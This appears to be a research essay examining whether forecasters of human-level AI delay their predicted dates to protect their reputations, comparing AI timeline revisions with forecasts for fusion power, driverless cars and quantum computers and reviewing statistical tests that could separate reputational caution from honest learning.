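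The inventor Ray Kurzweil has barely moved his date. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that people conversing with it by text could not tell it from a human. He gave the same year for human-level AI in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. An honest forecaster could keep a date this steady, though Kurzweil might just be stubborn. If a forecaster's belief is a bell curve centred on 2029 with a standard deviation of five years, twenty-two years without human-level AI move her date by only one year. Rapid progress gives her no reason to choose an earlier date if she expected it. Kurzweil's date hasn't passed yet, so his record can't show how he would react to a miss.

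In March 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen by the end of 2027. A forecaster afraid of a second miss would have allowed more time. An honest forecaster could still give both answers. If there is always a 50% chance of such AI arriving within the next year, there is a 25% chance that it won't have arrived after two years. But Musk also owns an AI company that raises money from investors, and predicting a near date helps it do so.

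### The rewards for an early date

Like Musk, anyone who raises money for an AI project has something to gain from an early date, because the cost is easier to justify if AI can be built soon. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won a very large grant from the European Union, but no such simulation had been built by 2019.

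Researchers can also benefit from predicting that a rival will succeed soon. In the 1980s, American researchers warned that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort to build intelligent computers, would leave the United States behind. In 1992, as the project was ending in disappointment, the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the threat to get more money from their own government. The testimony is second-hand and anonymous, but it describes researchers exaggerating how soon AI would come, which is the opposite of what the reputational hypothesis predicts.

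A field can also discourage late forecasts without financial incentives. If researchers only listen to critics of today's methods who propose better ones, someone who thinks nobody knows how to build AGI has nothing acceptable to say. That leaves the discussion to people with a plan, who tend to expect results sooner.

AI companies still predict near dates for AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction and expects it to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. It also notes that readers can't tell what probability Anthropic gives the prediction, and that some of the company's statements sound like more than 50%. A company that leaves its probability unclear can say, if the prediction fails, that it had only described a possibility.

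But the researchers at such companies may believe what they say. According to the AI Futures Project, some researchers its forecasters respect are "doubling down" on early dates both in public and in private. If the early dates were only for investors, we would expect these researchers to express more doubt in private. However, a conversation with well-known forecasters isn't entirely private, and optimists are more likely to work at such companies in the first place.

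Early predictions may also be more common in print even if everyone is honest. AI Impacts (2015) argues that people are more likely to publish a belief if they think others don't share it. It also argues that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years worries about it more, and so writes about it more, than someone who expects it in a hundred.

The way researchers collect predictions can add to the bias. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who expect AI in ten different decades of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. A collector would record five predictions with a median in the 2020s, while the median for all ten people is about 2050. Similarly, an early version of the collection behind Armstrong and Sotala's work listed Kurzweil as predicting AI by 2029 but listed no prediction for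 Kapor, who had bet against it.

AI Impacts estimated that such biases amount to less than a decade by comparing the dates in public statements with those in surveys. It made that comparison when typical forecasts were decades away. Kokotajlo now forecasts only a few years ahead, so we can't use that estimate to judge how biased his dates are.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have a reason to favour early dates. They want AI companies to pause or slow down, and they argue in the November update that a 2027 date makes this incredibly urgent. A later date would weaken their case. But in 2025 they also wanted governments to prepare for AGI, and they published later dates anyway, losing some influence in Washington if Marcus is right about Krishnan.

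### What forecasters say about their own motives

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their reasons for these changes, and neither says he gave a later date because he feared looking foolish or crying wolf. When a reader asked whether the authors had chosen a near date to scare people, one of them replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. Kokotajlo has said he now thinks *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, his third choice of title, would have been better than the titles with 2027 in them. His regret is about how they presented the forecast, which is different from adjusting the next forecast to avoid being wrong again.

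Lifland and Kokotajlo both say that other people influenced their dates. Lifland can't fully remember why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo reports being influenced towards a later date. He was estimating how quickly AI's boost to programmers' speed was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement. With his other assumptions (AI already makes programmers twice as fast, and an automated coder would correspond to twenty times), the slower rate moves his date from November 2027 to May 2028.

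This may well have been sensible, since employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them and other people's opinions are evidence. From the outside, though, it looks just like the pull toward consensus that economists attribute to concern for reputation. When a reader noted that the two men's dates weren't getting closer together, Lifland called this somewhat concerning. Forecasters who work together may feel some pressure to agree even if nobody asks them to.

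Lifland is also open about adding a safety margin. In April 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he thought the model probably contained mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, and that he would again choose a later date than the model's, though by a smaller margin. This is the clearest case here of someone deliberately moving a date later. But he published the model's date next to his own and explained the difference, so readers who disagreed with the margin could remove it. If he believed the later date, concern for his reputation did not distort his forecast.

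These accounts deserve some but not complete trust. Forecasters would cite new evidence whether or not they were afraid, because evidence is a respectable reason for changing a forecast and fear is not. They might also sincerely misjudge their own reasons. Kokotajlo seems aware of this problem. In February 2025 he named the argument that had convinced him, but added that it probably did so only because recent events had already shaped his intuitions. The August update acknowledges that the choice of numbers may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views." That possible bias weakens Kokotajlo's remark in the same update that three methods had independently given him nearly the same date, since he had guessed the inputs to all three.

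Admissions like these are more believable than the tidy reasons because they don't make the speaker look good. Statements from the time are also better evidence than memories, and most of Kokotajlo's record consists of dated public posts. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years, because by then there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which suggests that he was planning his finances around his forecast.

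## Slipping dates for fusion power, driverless cars and quantum computers

Forecast dates keep slipping for other technologies besides AI. Companies and researchers have been predicting when fusion power and driverless cars will arrive for decades, and many of the predicted years have passed. Some of these forecasts were published under the forecaster's name, while others come from surveys that publish only totals. If dates slip about as fast in anonymous forecasts as in named ones, fear of public embarrassment is unlikely to be the main cause.

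### Fusion power

A fusion power plant would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the sun. According to an old joke, fusion power is always thirty years away. Andrew Holland tells the joke with twenty years in his foreword to the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025). He runs the association, which represents private fusion companies.

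The joke that fusion power is always 30 years away implies that the date slips by one year per year. The real slippage seems to have been slower. Someone who believed the joke in 1976 would have expected fusion power in 2006. In 2025 the median answer among fusion companies was about 2035, so the date had slipped 29 years in 49 years. This is only a rough guide, because it compares a joke with a survey.

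Some of the old dates for fusion power depended on funding. The US government's 1976 plan for fusion research set out several possible budgets, each with its own date for a demonstration plant, except the lowest, which had none. If Congress then chose a low budget, that wouldn't make the early dates wrong, because they assumed more money. But a newspaper can print the year without the condition, and readers will later remember it as a broken promise.

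In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024), Holland recalls headlines from the 1960s and 1970s that predicted fusion power. He says the predictions failed because fusion is hard and, "even more importantly", because the promised funding never came. His association wants governments to spend more on fusion, so he has an interest in treating funding as the main reason.

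The association has surveyed fusion companies every year since 2021, and its main question is when a fusion plant will first supply electricity to a grid.

| Year of survey | Companies surveyed | Expect it by the end of the 2030s | Expect it by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | 71% | – |
| 2022 | 33 | 93% | – |
| 2023 | 43 | 88% | 64% |
| 2024 | 45 | 89% | 70% |
| 2025 | 53 | 84% | 53% |
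| 2026 | 56 | 71% | – |

The 2021 figure, from The Engineer, is the share of companies that thought a 2030s target was achievable, which is a weaker claim than expecting it to be met. The 2022 figure comes from Nuclear Engineering International, the 2023 figure from a presentation by the Fusion Industry Association (2024), and the 2026 figure from Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026).

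Holland wrote in 2024 that "We have not seen timelines slip", and up to then he was right. The companies answer in five-year bands. If we spread their answers evenly within each band, the median answer was 2034 in both 2023 and 2024, then 2035 in 2025. The date therefore slipped by about one year in two years, half the rate expected under a constant hazard.

The fall from 89% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 is harder to explain by the passage of time. Only five of the 37 companies that answered in 2024 expected a plant before 2031, so two more years without one should have barely changed the share. Physics World nevertheless writes that confidence has grown, because it compares 2026 with 2021.

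Part of the fall may be due to wording. Physics World describes the 71% as companies that expect fusion electricity "by the 2030s", which might exclude those that expect it sooner. In that case, the comparable figure for 2025 is 78%, not 84%. The list of companies also changed, with six new entrants and three withdrawals (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Even if all six newcomers had named a date after the 2030s and the rest had answered as in 2025, the share would have fallen only to about 75%.

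The companies raised a record $4.5 billion in the year before the 2026 survey, so a lack of new money isn't the obvious cause either. They may have learned how much more they need. The association first asked about this in 2025, and the answers totaled more than $77 billion, eight times what the industry had raised.

The companies are more optimistic about themselves than about their industry. In 2025, 31 of 41 expected to deliver power to the grid by the end of 2035, but only 24 of 45 expected *any* plant to have done so by then. At least seven companies therefore expected to succeed by 2035 but didn't say that any plant would. Up to eight skipped the question about the industry, which could account for all of these cases. Still, the gap fits the companies' incentives, because investors care about a company's own date and the association prints each company's target year for a pilot plant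 next to its name. If companies feared embarrassment above all, they would have given the later date for their own plants.

### Carmakers' deadlines

Several carmakers gave dates for driverless cars that have now passed. Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2019), in *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, traced what four companies did as their deadlines approached.

- Nissan said in 2013 that it would have fully automated vehicles in 2020. In 2017 it changed the year to 2022.
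- BMW said in 2016 that its first fully automated cars would be in production by 2021. In 2018 it presented the model it planned to build that year, which still had a steering wheel and was only highly automated.
- Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully automated cars for commercial ride sharing in 2021. Its website still gave that year in May 2019, for a vehicle that would stay within a mapped area.
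- The parts maker Continental said in 2016 that it would be ready to produce fully automated cars by 2025, and it said the same in 2018.

Only Nissan named a later year, and its date slipped by two years over a period of about four years. The others kept their dates through two or three years of disappointing progress. BMW kept its year but promised less, which protects a forecasting record without changing the date. Its engineers may simply have found that the original car was not feasible, but a reader who looked only at the year would have missed the reduced promise.

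This looks more like attachment to an old forecast than fear of a new error. But the deadlines were two or more years away, so the companies had not yet failed publicly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that carmakers have a conflict of interest when they predict a product they hope to sell.

In the late 1980s Ray Kurzweil predicted that a "cybernetic chauffeur" would be driving people's cars by about 2000. In 2012 he admitted that he had been wrong, but added that the prediction was "not all wrong", given what Google's driverless cars could do. Tetlock's political experts defended their failures in much the same way. The miss apparently didn't make Kurzweil more cautious in general, since he kept his 2029 date for human-level AI.

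### Executives surveyed three times

McKinsey, a management consultancy, has surveyed people in the driverless-car industry about every two years since 2021. Its clients include companies in the markets it writes about. The surveys are useful here because McKinsey asks about similar events each time and publishes only group results.

Most of the forecasts concern "Level 4" vehicles, which drive without human help but only in certain places or conditions. McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports a 2021 survey of 75 executives, who expected private cars that could drive themselves on motorways by 2024 or 2025, and driverless trucks and large-scale robotaxi services in 2026 or later. Executives at start-ups gave earlier dates than those at established firms.

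McKinsey's survey *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that by 2023 the expected dates for driverless vehicles had slipped by two to three years on average. Respondents expected large-scale robotaxi services in 2030 and driverless trucks between 2028 and 2031. The survey suggests that technical obstacles and a shortage of capital caused the delay. Respondents also raised their estimates of the investment needed before launch by 30% to 100%. If they had only wanted a safer date, they would have had no need to change their cost estimates.

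By the next survey, about two years later, the dates had slipped by another one to two years on average. According to McKinsey's *Where to next?*, experts now expected large-scale robotaxi service worldwide in 2030 rather than 2029. (The earlier article had given 2030, so McKinsey may have rounded one of the two figures.) The expected date for driverless trucks had moved from 2031 to 2032, and the date for private cars that drive themselves in cities had moved from 2030 to 2032.

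Forecast dates for driverless cars had been slipping by one to one and a half years per year, but this slowed to between half a year and one year. Slippage should have sped up if missed dates had made the industry steadily more fearful. Meanwhile, robotaxis had begun to work. *Where to next?* reports more than 700,000 fully driverless rides a week, mostly in the United States and China.

The averages could also have moved because different people answered the surveys. Some companies left the market around 2023, and if optimistic start-ups were among them, the average forecast date would have moved later without anyone changing a forecast.

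A missed deadline can delay driverless cars further, because investors lose patience and fewer engineers work on the problem, which lowers the chance of success in any given year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists what happened after progress disappointed investors: Uber gave up developing self-driving cars in 2020, Lyft did so in 2021, and the valuations of self-driving start-ups fell by 81% in the two years to October 2022. A forecaster can therefore have good reason to name a later year after a miss, even if she doesn't care what anyone thinks of her.

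Forecasts by people outside the industry have also become less optimistic. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) reviews forecasts of highly automated vehicles and finds that studies published before 2019 were more optimistic than recent ones. Most of these studies are by different people, so few of the later authors can have been correcting their own earlier dates.

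### Forecasts from 18,970 strangers

In an independent series of surveys between June 2014 and January 2019, Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked 18,970 people in 128 countries when most cars in their country would be able to drive fully automatically. The anonymous participants came from a website that pays people for small online tasks.

Their median answer was 2030. In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, 15% to 22% of people said it would happen by 2020, but in 2018 only 3% to 5% did. If people answer honestly, most of these early answers should disappear as 2020 approaches, because a country can't replace most of its cars in two years.

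This comparison uses only each person's first answer, so nobody in it could have been revising an earlier forecast or trying to avoid repeating an error. Members of the public who had never made a forecast still became less optimistic, although critics could easily have blamed a loss of nerve if a carmaker had changed its date over the same years.

When people took part more than once, 39.4% gave a later year than before, 35.3% gave an earlier one, and the remaining quarter gave the same year. The tilt toward later dates is slight, and smaller than we would expect if everyone had assumed a constant hazard and remembered their last answer. Many people had probably forgotten it and guessed again.

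Anonymity doesn't make these guesses good. When the same researchers asked people at a technical university, the median answer was 2040, ten years later than the public's. People with professional reputations don't always agree either. In 2016, Steven Shladover, a pioneer of research on automated driving, gave 2075 as a firm date for the arrival of cars able to drive in every situation, when much of the industry was promising 2021.

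### Quantum computers

A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects private data. Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute, which studies risks to the financial sector, and the security company evolutionQ have surveyed experts every year about when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, within 24 hours.

The experts give probabilities for fixed periods instead of dates. They choose from ranges, so the organisers average the answers in two ways, one more optimistic about progress than the other. In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, the more optimistic average for the next ten years rose from 27% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, and the chance for the next five years rose from 6% to 11%. In the 2024 report, Mosca and Piani suggested that the threat might be closer than people had thought.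 In the 2025 report, the chance is between 28% and 49% for the next ten years and between 51% and 70% for the next fifteen.

Each survey covers a new ten-year window, so the passage of time alone can't raise the estimated probability. If the yearly chance of success were constant and known, the estimate would stay the same. If that chance were unknown, the estimate would fall slightly with each year that passed without success. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the optimistic average implies a 50% date of about 2042 in the 2023 survey and about 2035 in the 2025 survey, some seven years earlier.

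The panel shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. Departures alone can't explain the change. Even if the eleven missing experts had all given a zero probability in 2023, the average of the others would have been only 44%, still below 49%. New members who expected early dates could account for the rest. Opinions also vary widely within the panel. *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that half of the experts put the ten-year chance at roughly 50% or more, and six put it above 70%.

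Real progress is the simplest explanation, but the incentives also favour early dates. The Global Risk Institute's 2024 report discloses that evolutionQ sells products that protect data against quantum computers. The experts surveyed don't necessarily share that interest, but they may consider it worse to warn too late than too early. Attackers can copy encrypted data today and read it once a quantum computer can decrypt it, so a late warning does irreversible harm. The cautious forecast is therefore the early one, as with estimates of other countries' nuclear weapons.

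### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan's government has surveyed experts about the future of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs the surveys. They use the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer the same questions again. The organisers hope that people will reconsider and that opinions will converge without anyone deferring to a famous colleague.

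NISTEP's invitation to its 2024 survey, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), describes about 836 topics in eight fields. Respondents estimate when each will become reality, looking ahead to 2055. The first round closed at the end of July, and the second, open only to people who had answered the first, was due to start in August.

Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* compares the two rounds of an earlier survey in the series. For about 20% of the topics, the predicted date of realisation moved two or three years later in the second round. If the other dates did not change, the average shift across all topics was about half a year.

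Forecast dates would be expected to slip very little over a few weeks or months. The respondents were anonymous, and none of their forecasts could have been proved wrong between the rounds. Neither the passage of time nor public embarrassment can explain why these dates moved later.

A pull toward the consensus doesn't explain the later median by itself either, because it bunches the answers around the median without moving it. The median moves later only if some people with early dates jump past the old median or drop out before the second round. Experts may jump if they take their colleagues' doubts as a sign of obstacles they had overlooked. That would be honest learning from other people's answers, which alone can make a date slip by two or three years.

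NISTEP also sorted old topics into fully, partially and not realised, and its panels discussed why the last group had failed. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come true at least in part.

About twenty years after each survey, 28% of the first survey's topics had been fully realised, compared with only 10% of the fifth's. With partial successes included, the shares were 64% and 68%, so the decline appears only in the count of fully realised topics. The organisers may have chosen harder topics over time, or the assessors may have become stricter.

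These results don't show whether Japanese experts became more cautious. Caution changes the date an expert gives for a technology, not whether the technology arrives. The surveys also looked about thirty years ahead, so a topic that had not come true after twenty years wasn't necessarily late. To measure growing caution, researchers would need the dates experts gave in successive surveys for the same topic, worded the same way.

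### How fast the dates slipped, and why

The table compares the dated forecasts. The McKinsey rows use 2025 as the assumed year of the latest survey, and the last row uses the constant-hazard conversion for quantum computers.

| Event and forecaster | Earlier forecast (horizon) | Later forecast (horizon) | Slippage per year elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fusion electricity on a grid, fusion companies | 2023: 2034 (11 years) | 2025: 2035 (10 years) | 0.5 years |
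| Fully automated vehicles, Nissan | 2013: 2020 (7 years) | 2017: 2022 (5 years) | 0.5 years |
| Large-scale robotaxis, McKinsey's respondents | 2021: 2026 or later (5 years or more) | 2023: 2029 or 2030 (6 or 7 years) | at most 2 years |
| Large-scale robotaxis, McKinsey's respondents | 2023: 2029 (6 years) | 2025: 2030 (5 years) | 0.5 years |
| Driverless trucks, McKinsey's respondents | 2023: 2031 (8 years) | 2025: 2032 (7 years) | 0.5 years |
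| Private cars that drive themselves in cities, McKinsey's respondents | 2023: 2030 (7 years) | 2025: 2032 (7 years) | 1 year |
| Code-breaking quantum computer, expert panel | 2023: 2042 (19 years) | 2025: 2035 (10 years) | more than 3 years earlier |

Apart from robotaxis between 2021 and 2023, no date in the table slipped by more than one year per year. Ana's date slipped by eleven years in eleven years, faster than most of these but within the range. Nissan, the only forecaster in the table whose name appeared next to its date, postponed its date no faster than the unnamed respondents. BMW, Ford and Continental didn't postpone theirs at all in the years that Bazilinskyy and colleagues covered.

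Where dates slipped faster than the passage of time can explain, there is usually a visible cause. For driverless cars between 2021 and 2023, investors had withdrawn money, companies had closed, and cost estimates had risen. McKinsey suggests these causes but doesn't test them, though the withdrawals and closures did happen. Fusion companies' loss of confidence between 2024 and 2026 has no clear cause, since investment was coming in faster than before. No cause is on record for Nissan's change of year either, but its date slipped two years over four years, which is less than a constant hazard would produce, so the change may not need one.

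The closest thing to a documented reputational motive is Holland's 2024 statement that, because the old predictions failed, "fusion scientists and energy stakeholders have a right to be cautious about bold timelines". He was defending caution in general and didn't mention anyone who had published a later date than they believed. Scientists who had seen fusion disappoint for fifty years would also have good reason to sincerely expect a later date. And most of the companies he represents have made bold forecasts, promising electricity in the early 2030s despite their field's reputation for missing its dates.

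## Tests that could separate reputation from learning

Researchers can separate fear for reputation from learning only where the two have different effects, such as on how a forecaster revises her forecasts or on what she says in private. The weakest tests use already published forecasts, and the strongest randomly assign which forecasters have an audience.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

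Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether forecasters' revisions can be predicted from their earlier ones, as honest revisions should not be. The test needs several forecasts of the same event by the same forecaster. The researcher calculates each revision and fits the line

this revision = c + λ × previous revision + noise.

For an honest forecaster, λ is zero, so one revision doesn't predict the next. If λ is 0.5, a forecaster who changes an estimate by ten points tends to change it by another five in the same direction. Nordhaus found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices.

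Averaging forecasts exaggerates how slowly forecasters revise them. In *Why economic forecasts are slow to change*, Dovern describes more than 35,000 forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. When he and his colleagues used each country's average forecast, λ clustered around 0.5 to 0.6, compared with around 0.2 for individual forecasters. A researcher who tested the median date from a series of AI surveys might therefore find a sluggishness that few of the respondents share.

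A positive λ in one person's record can come from reluctance to revise or slowness to take in news, but it is not a sign that the person fears being wrong again. If Ana adds four years to her forecast after her miss and keeps that margin, the change appears in a single revision, and her later revisions follow the evidence as before. If her fear fades and she drops the margin, her next revision moves in the opposite direction and λ turns negative.

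The test also works badly on forecast dates. Suppose half the forecasters assume a known constant hazard, so their dates slip by one year per year, and the other half assume an unknown hazard with a = 1/2, so their dates slip by four years per year. In the pooled data, everyone whose date moved a lot last year moves it a lot again this year, so λ comes out as 1 even though nobody is holding anything back. Fixed-year probabilities avoid this problem if the data include events that did happen.

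Even a good record of one forecaster's revisions is short. Between February 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date later four times and then earlier three times, so in five of the six pairs of consecutive revisions, both went in the same direction. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been an 11% chance of at least five pairs matching.

### Changes of mind and gains in certainty

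Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes. For an honest forecaster, the two should match on average. Their test uses a series of probabilities for one yes-or-no question, such as whether HLMI will exist by 2040. If p₀ is the first probability, p_T the last, and p_t and p_(t+1) any two in a row, then

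movement = the sum of (p_(t+1) − p_t)² over all revisions,

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T).

The uncertainty p(1 − p) is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and it is zero once the answer is known.

Suppose Ana starts at 50% and revises three times, to 40%, 55% and 35%. Her movement is 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.0725. Her uncertainty has fallen from 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, a reduction of 0.0225. Her movement is more than three times what her gain in certainty would justify. A forecaster who protected her reputation by holding back part of each revision would tend to show too little movement.

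One record rarely proves anything, because the match holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin show that an honest forecaster who starts at 50% will have a total movement above 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Ana would have to swing between 20% and 80% eight times to exceed that. No single record can fail the test for having too little movement. For pooled records, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take more than 40 records like Ana's. The records should also be independent, but forty people forecasting HLMI mostly react to the same news.

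The test can be badly misleading while the event has not yet happened. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will lose an election if he makes a single gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so if he wins, an honest observer's forecasts will have risen in many tiny steps, as a stubborn person's would.

Waiting for AI can produce the same pattern in reverse. A forecaster who knows that an event has a constant hazard might give it a 50% chance of happening by year 25. If it doesn't happen and she updates every five years, her next three probabilities for that deadline are 43%, 34% and 24%. Her movement is about 0.023 and her uncertainty reduction about 0.068, so she seems to have moved only a third as much as she should have, even though her forecasts are honest. The rest of the expected movement occurs in the cases where the event happens, which this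 sequence leaves out. Forecasts collected before AI arrives will therefore make honest people look reluctant to revise.

A forecaster who revises out of fear can also pass the test. If Ana cuts her probability from 50% to 35% only because she is afraid, her movement and her uncertainty reduction are both 0.0225. Any single revision that starts from 50% passes exactly, whatever the reason for it. Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at catching a drift toward one particular answer. Fear of predicting too early a date would cause this kind of drift, toward "not by 2040".

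Researchers also can't simply use forecast dates instead. Augenblick and Rabin prove that unless researchers know how uncertain a forecaster was, they can't rule out that she was honest, however erratic her sequence of expected values. A ten-year change that would be large for someone nearly sure of the 2030s would be small for someone who gives the 2200s a fair chance.

They applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Reluctance to revise would not produce this excess movement. Random reporting errors could, but they would have to be so large that a forecaster who believed 50% might report anything from about 25% to 75%.

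### Which errors a forecaster avoids

Events tend to arrive before the dates of a forecaster who would rather be late than early. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, work backwards from a forecaster's errors to how much each kind of error costs her. Let e be the outcome minus the forecast, so that e is positive when the event comes after her date. Her loss is

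[α + (1 − 2α) × 1(e < 0)] × |e|^p,

where 1(e < 0) equals one when the event comes before her date and zero otherwise. With p = 1, this is the asymmetric loss described earlier, with a cost of α for each year too early and 1 − α for each year too late. The simplest estimate of α is then the share of events that arrived by her date. A value of 0.5 means that she minds both errors equally.

Elliott and his co-authors applied the method to forecasts of government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, with about 20 forecasts for each country. For each of Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the IMF predicted a larger deficit than the one that followed in 15 or 17 of its 20 current-year forecasts. The estimates imply that the IMF minded underestimating a deficit at least three times as much as overestimating one. Elliott and his co-authors advise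 caution because the samples are small.

An estimate of α can't show why errors in one direction would be worse for a forecaster than errors in the other, or even that they are. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) covers 108 participants in the anonymous Philadelphia survey. Nearly 30% failed a test of rationality that assumed errors in both directions were equally bad, but only about 5% failed when the test let one direction be worse, which is what chance alone would produce. So a preference for erring in one direction could explain the errors. But Elliott and colleagues add that with so few forecasts per person, the test would probably miss many people whose judgement was poor.

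They included only participants who had answered in at least 20 quarters, and even 20 is barely enough. If being early is three times as bad for a forecaster as being late, the events should arrive by her date 75% of the time. To reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the two errors are equally bad for her, at least 15 of her 20 events must arrive by her date, which would happen only about 62% of the time. The reputational hypothesis also requires α to rise after a public miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 0.5 to 0.75, a researcher would need nearly 60 resolved forecasts from before the miss and as many from after it.

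HLMI will arrive at most once. A forecaster with one resolved forecast of it gets an estimate of 0 or 1, whatever her motives. Asking more people doesn't help much, because if HLMI arrives in 2033, everyone who named a later year will be wrong in the same direction for the same reason. Until it arrives, we can score only the forecasts that were too early, so the estimate is 0 for everybody and they all seem to prefer early dates.

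Researchers could use forecasts of narrower milestones instead, such as benchmark scores, since many of these resolve within a year or two. However, an expert who isn't embarrassed by mispredicting a benchmark score may still fear being wrong about HLMI.

### What colleagues are thought to believe

If professional pressure keeps experts from mentioning early dates in public, each expert will hear fewer early forecasts than colleagues privately hold, and will guess that the others expect the event later than they really do. A researcher can check this by asking all the experts for their own forecasts in confidence and for a guess at the group's median, then comparing the guesses with the actual median.

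For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Each expert estimated the chance that such systems would exist by 2040 and guessed the median answer of others in the same field. The experts' pay depended partly on how accurate their guesses were.

| Group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
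|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasting (7 people) | 30% | 15% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues by 18 percentage points (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from expressing short timelines, making such views seem rarer than they are. Pressure in that direction is consistent with the reputational hypothesis, but the pressure they describe would come from the risk of seeming eccentric, and the result doesn't link it to an earlier failed prediction.

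Caviola and Saad offer three other explanations and draw no firm conclusion. Participants may have thought they had special insight, or that other people were generally too conservative. The survey may also have attracted people with unusually short timelines, and participants may not have allowed for this. A larger survey of AI researchers that Caviola and Saad cite partly supports the last explanation. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050, ten years later than the AI experts in this survey. If those experts were picturing typical AI researchers when they guessed 32%, they may have been about right. The professional forecasters also erred in the opposite direction, though there were only seven of them.

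A better version would ask respondents to guess both what their colleagues would say in confidence and what those colleagues would say under their own names. Not knowing colleagues' beliefs would affect both guesses, so the gap between them would be better evidence of pressure. To link that pressure to past errors, the survey could ask separately about colleagues who have made a famous wrong prediction and those who haven't. The answers would still be opinions about other people's motives, and a profession can share a mistaken belief about how cautious its members are.

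### Publicised and unnoticed misses

A more direct test compares forecasters who have had a publicised miss with similar forecasters who haven't, before and after the miss. The researcher needs at least two dated forecasts from each person and calculates the percentage by which each person's horizon grew. If horizons grew by 40% among those with a miss and by 10% among the others, the relative difference is about 27% (1.4/1.1 ≈ 1.27).

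This comparison is confounded because people whose dates have passed also had more to learn. Consider two forecasters with an unknown hazard and a = 1, one with a median wait of 10 years and the other with a median wait of 40. After ten years without the event, the first should have a median wait of 20 years, double the original, and the second a median wait of 50, a quarter longer than the original. The ratio of new wait to old would be 60% higher for the first forecaster even if neither cared about reputation.

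Matching people on their original dates removes part of this problem. The ideal comparison is between two people who named the same year for the same reasons, one whom newspapers mocked and one whom nobody noticed. Both have the same failure to learn from, but only one has been embarrassed. Anonymous surveys could supply people whose wrong forecasts went unnoticed, since some respondents must have named years that have now passed. The panel of 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 is too small for this.

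Journalists don't choose which forecasters to publicize at random, though. They prefer bold claims by famous people, who may differ from other forecasters in how readily they change their minds. Someone who becomes well known for predicting an unusually early date may also have arrived at it partly by chance, in which case their next date will probably be later whether or not the first was publicized.

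The timing of revisions could also help separate reputation from learning. Ana's forecast failed when 2025 ended, but she learned almost nothing about machines between 31 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Her honest probability for 2040 should have changed gradually during 2025, with no jump at the end. If many forecasters suddenly cut their probabilities just after their own deadlines passed, and people with later deadlines did not, learning from progress in the field would be a poor explanation. Inattention would still be a good one, because many people look at an old forecast only when its date arrives and then report a year's worth of learning all at once.

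### Private forecasts and bets

Researchers could avoid most of these differences between people by collecting two forecasts from the same person. A forecaster could give a researcher a sealed date before publishing one. If her sealed and published dates matched before one of her predictions failed, but her sealed dates were several years earlier than her published ones afterwards, she would be publishing something other than her belief.

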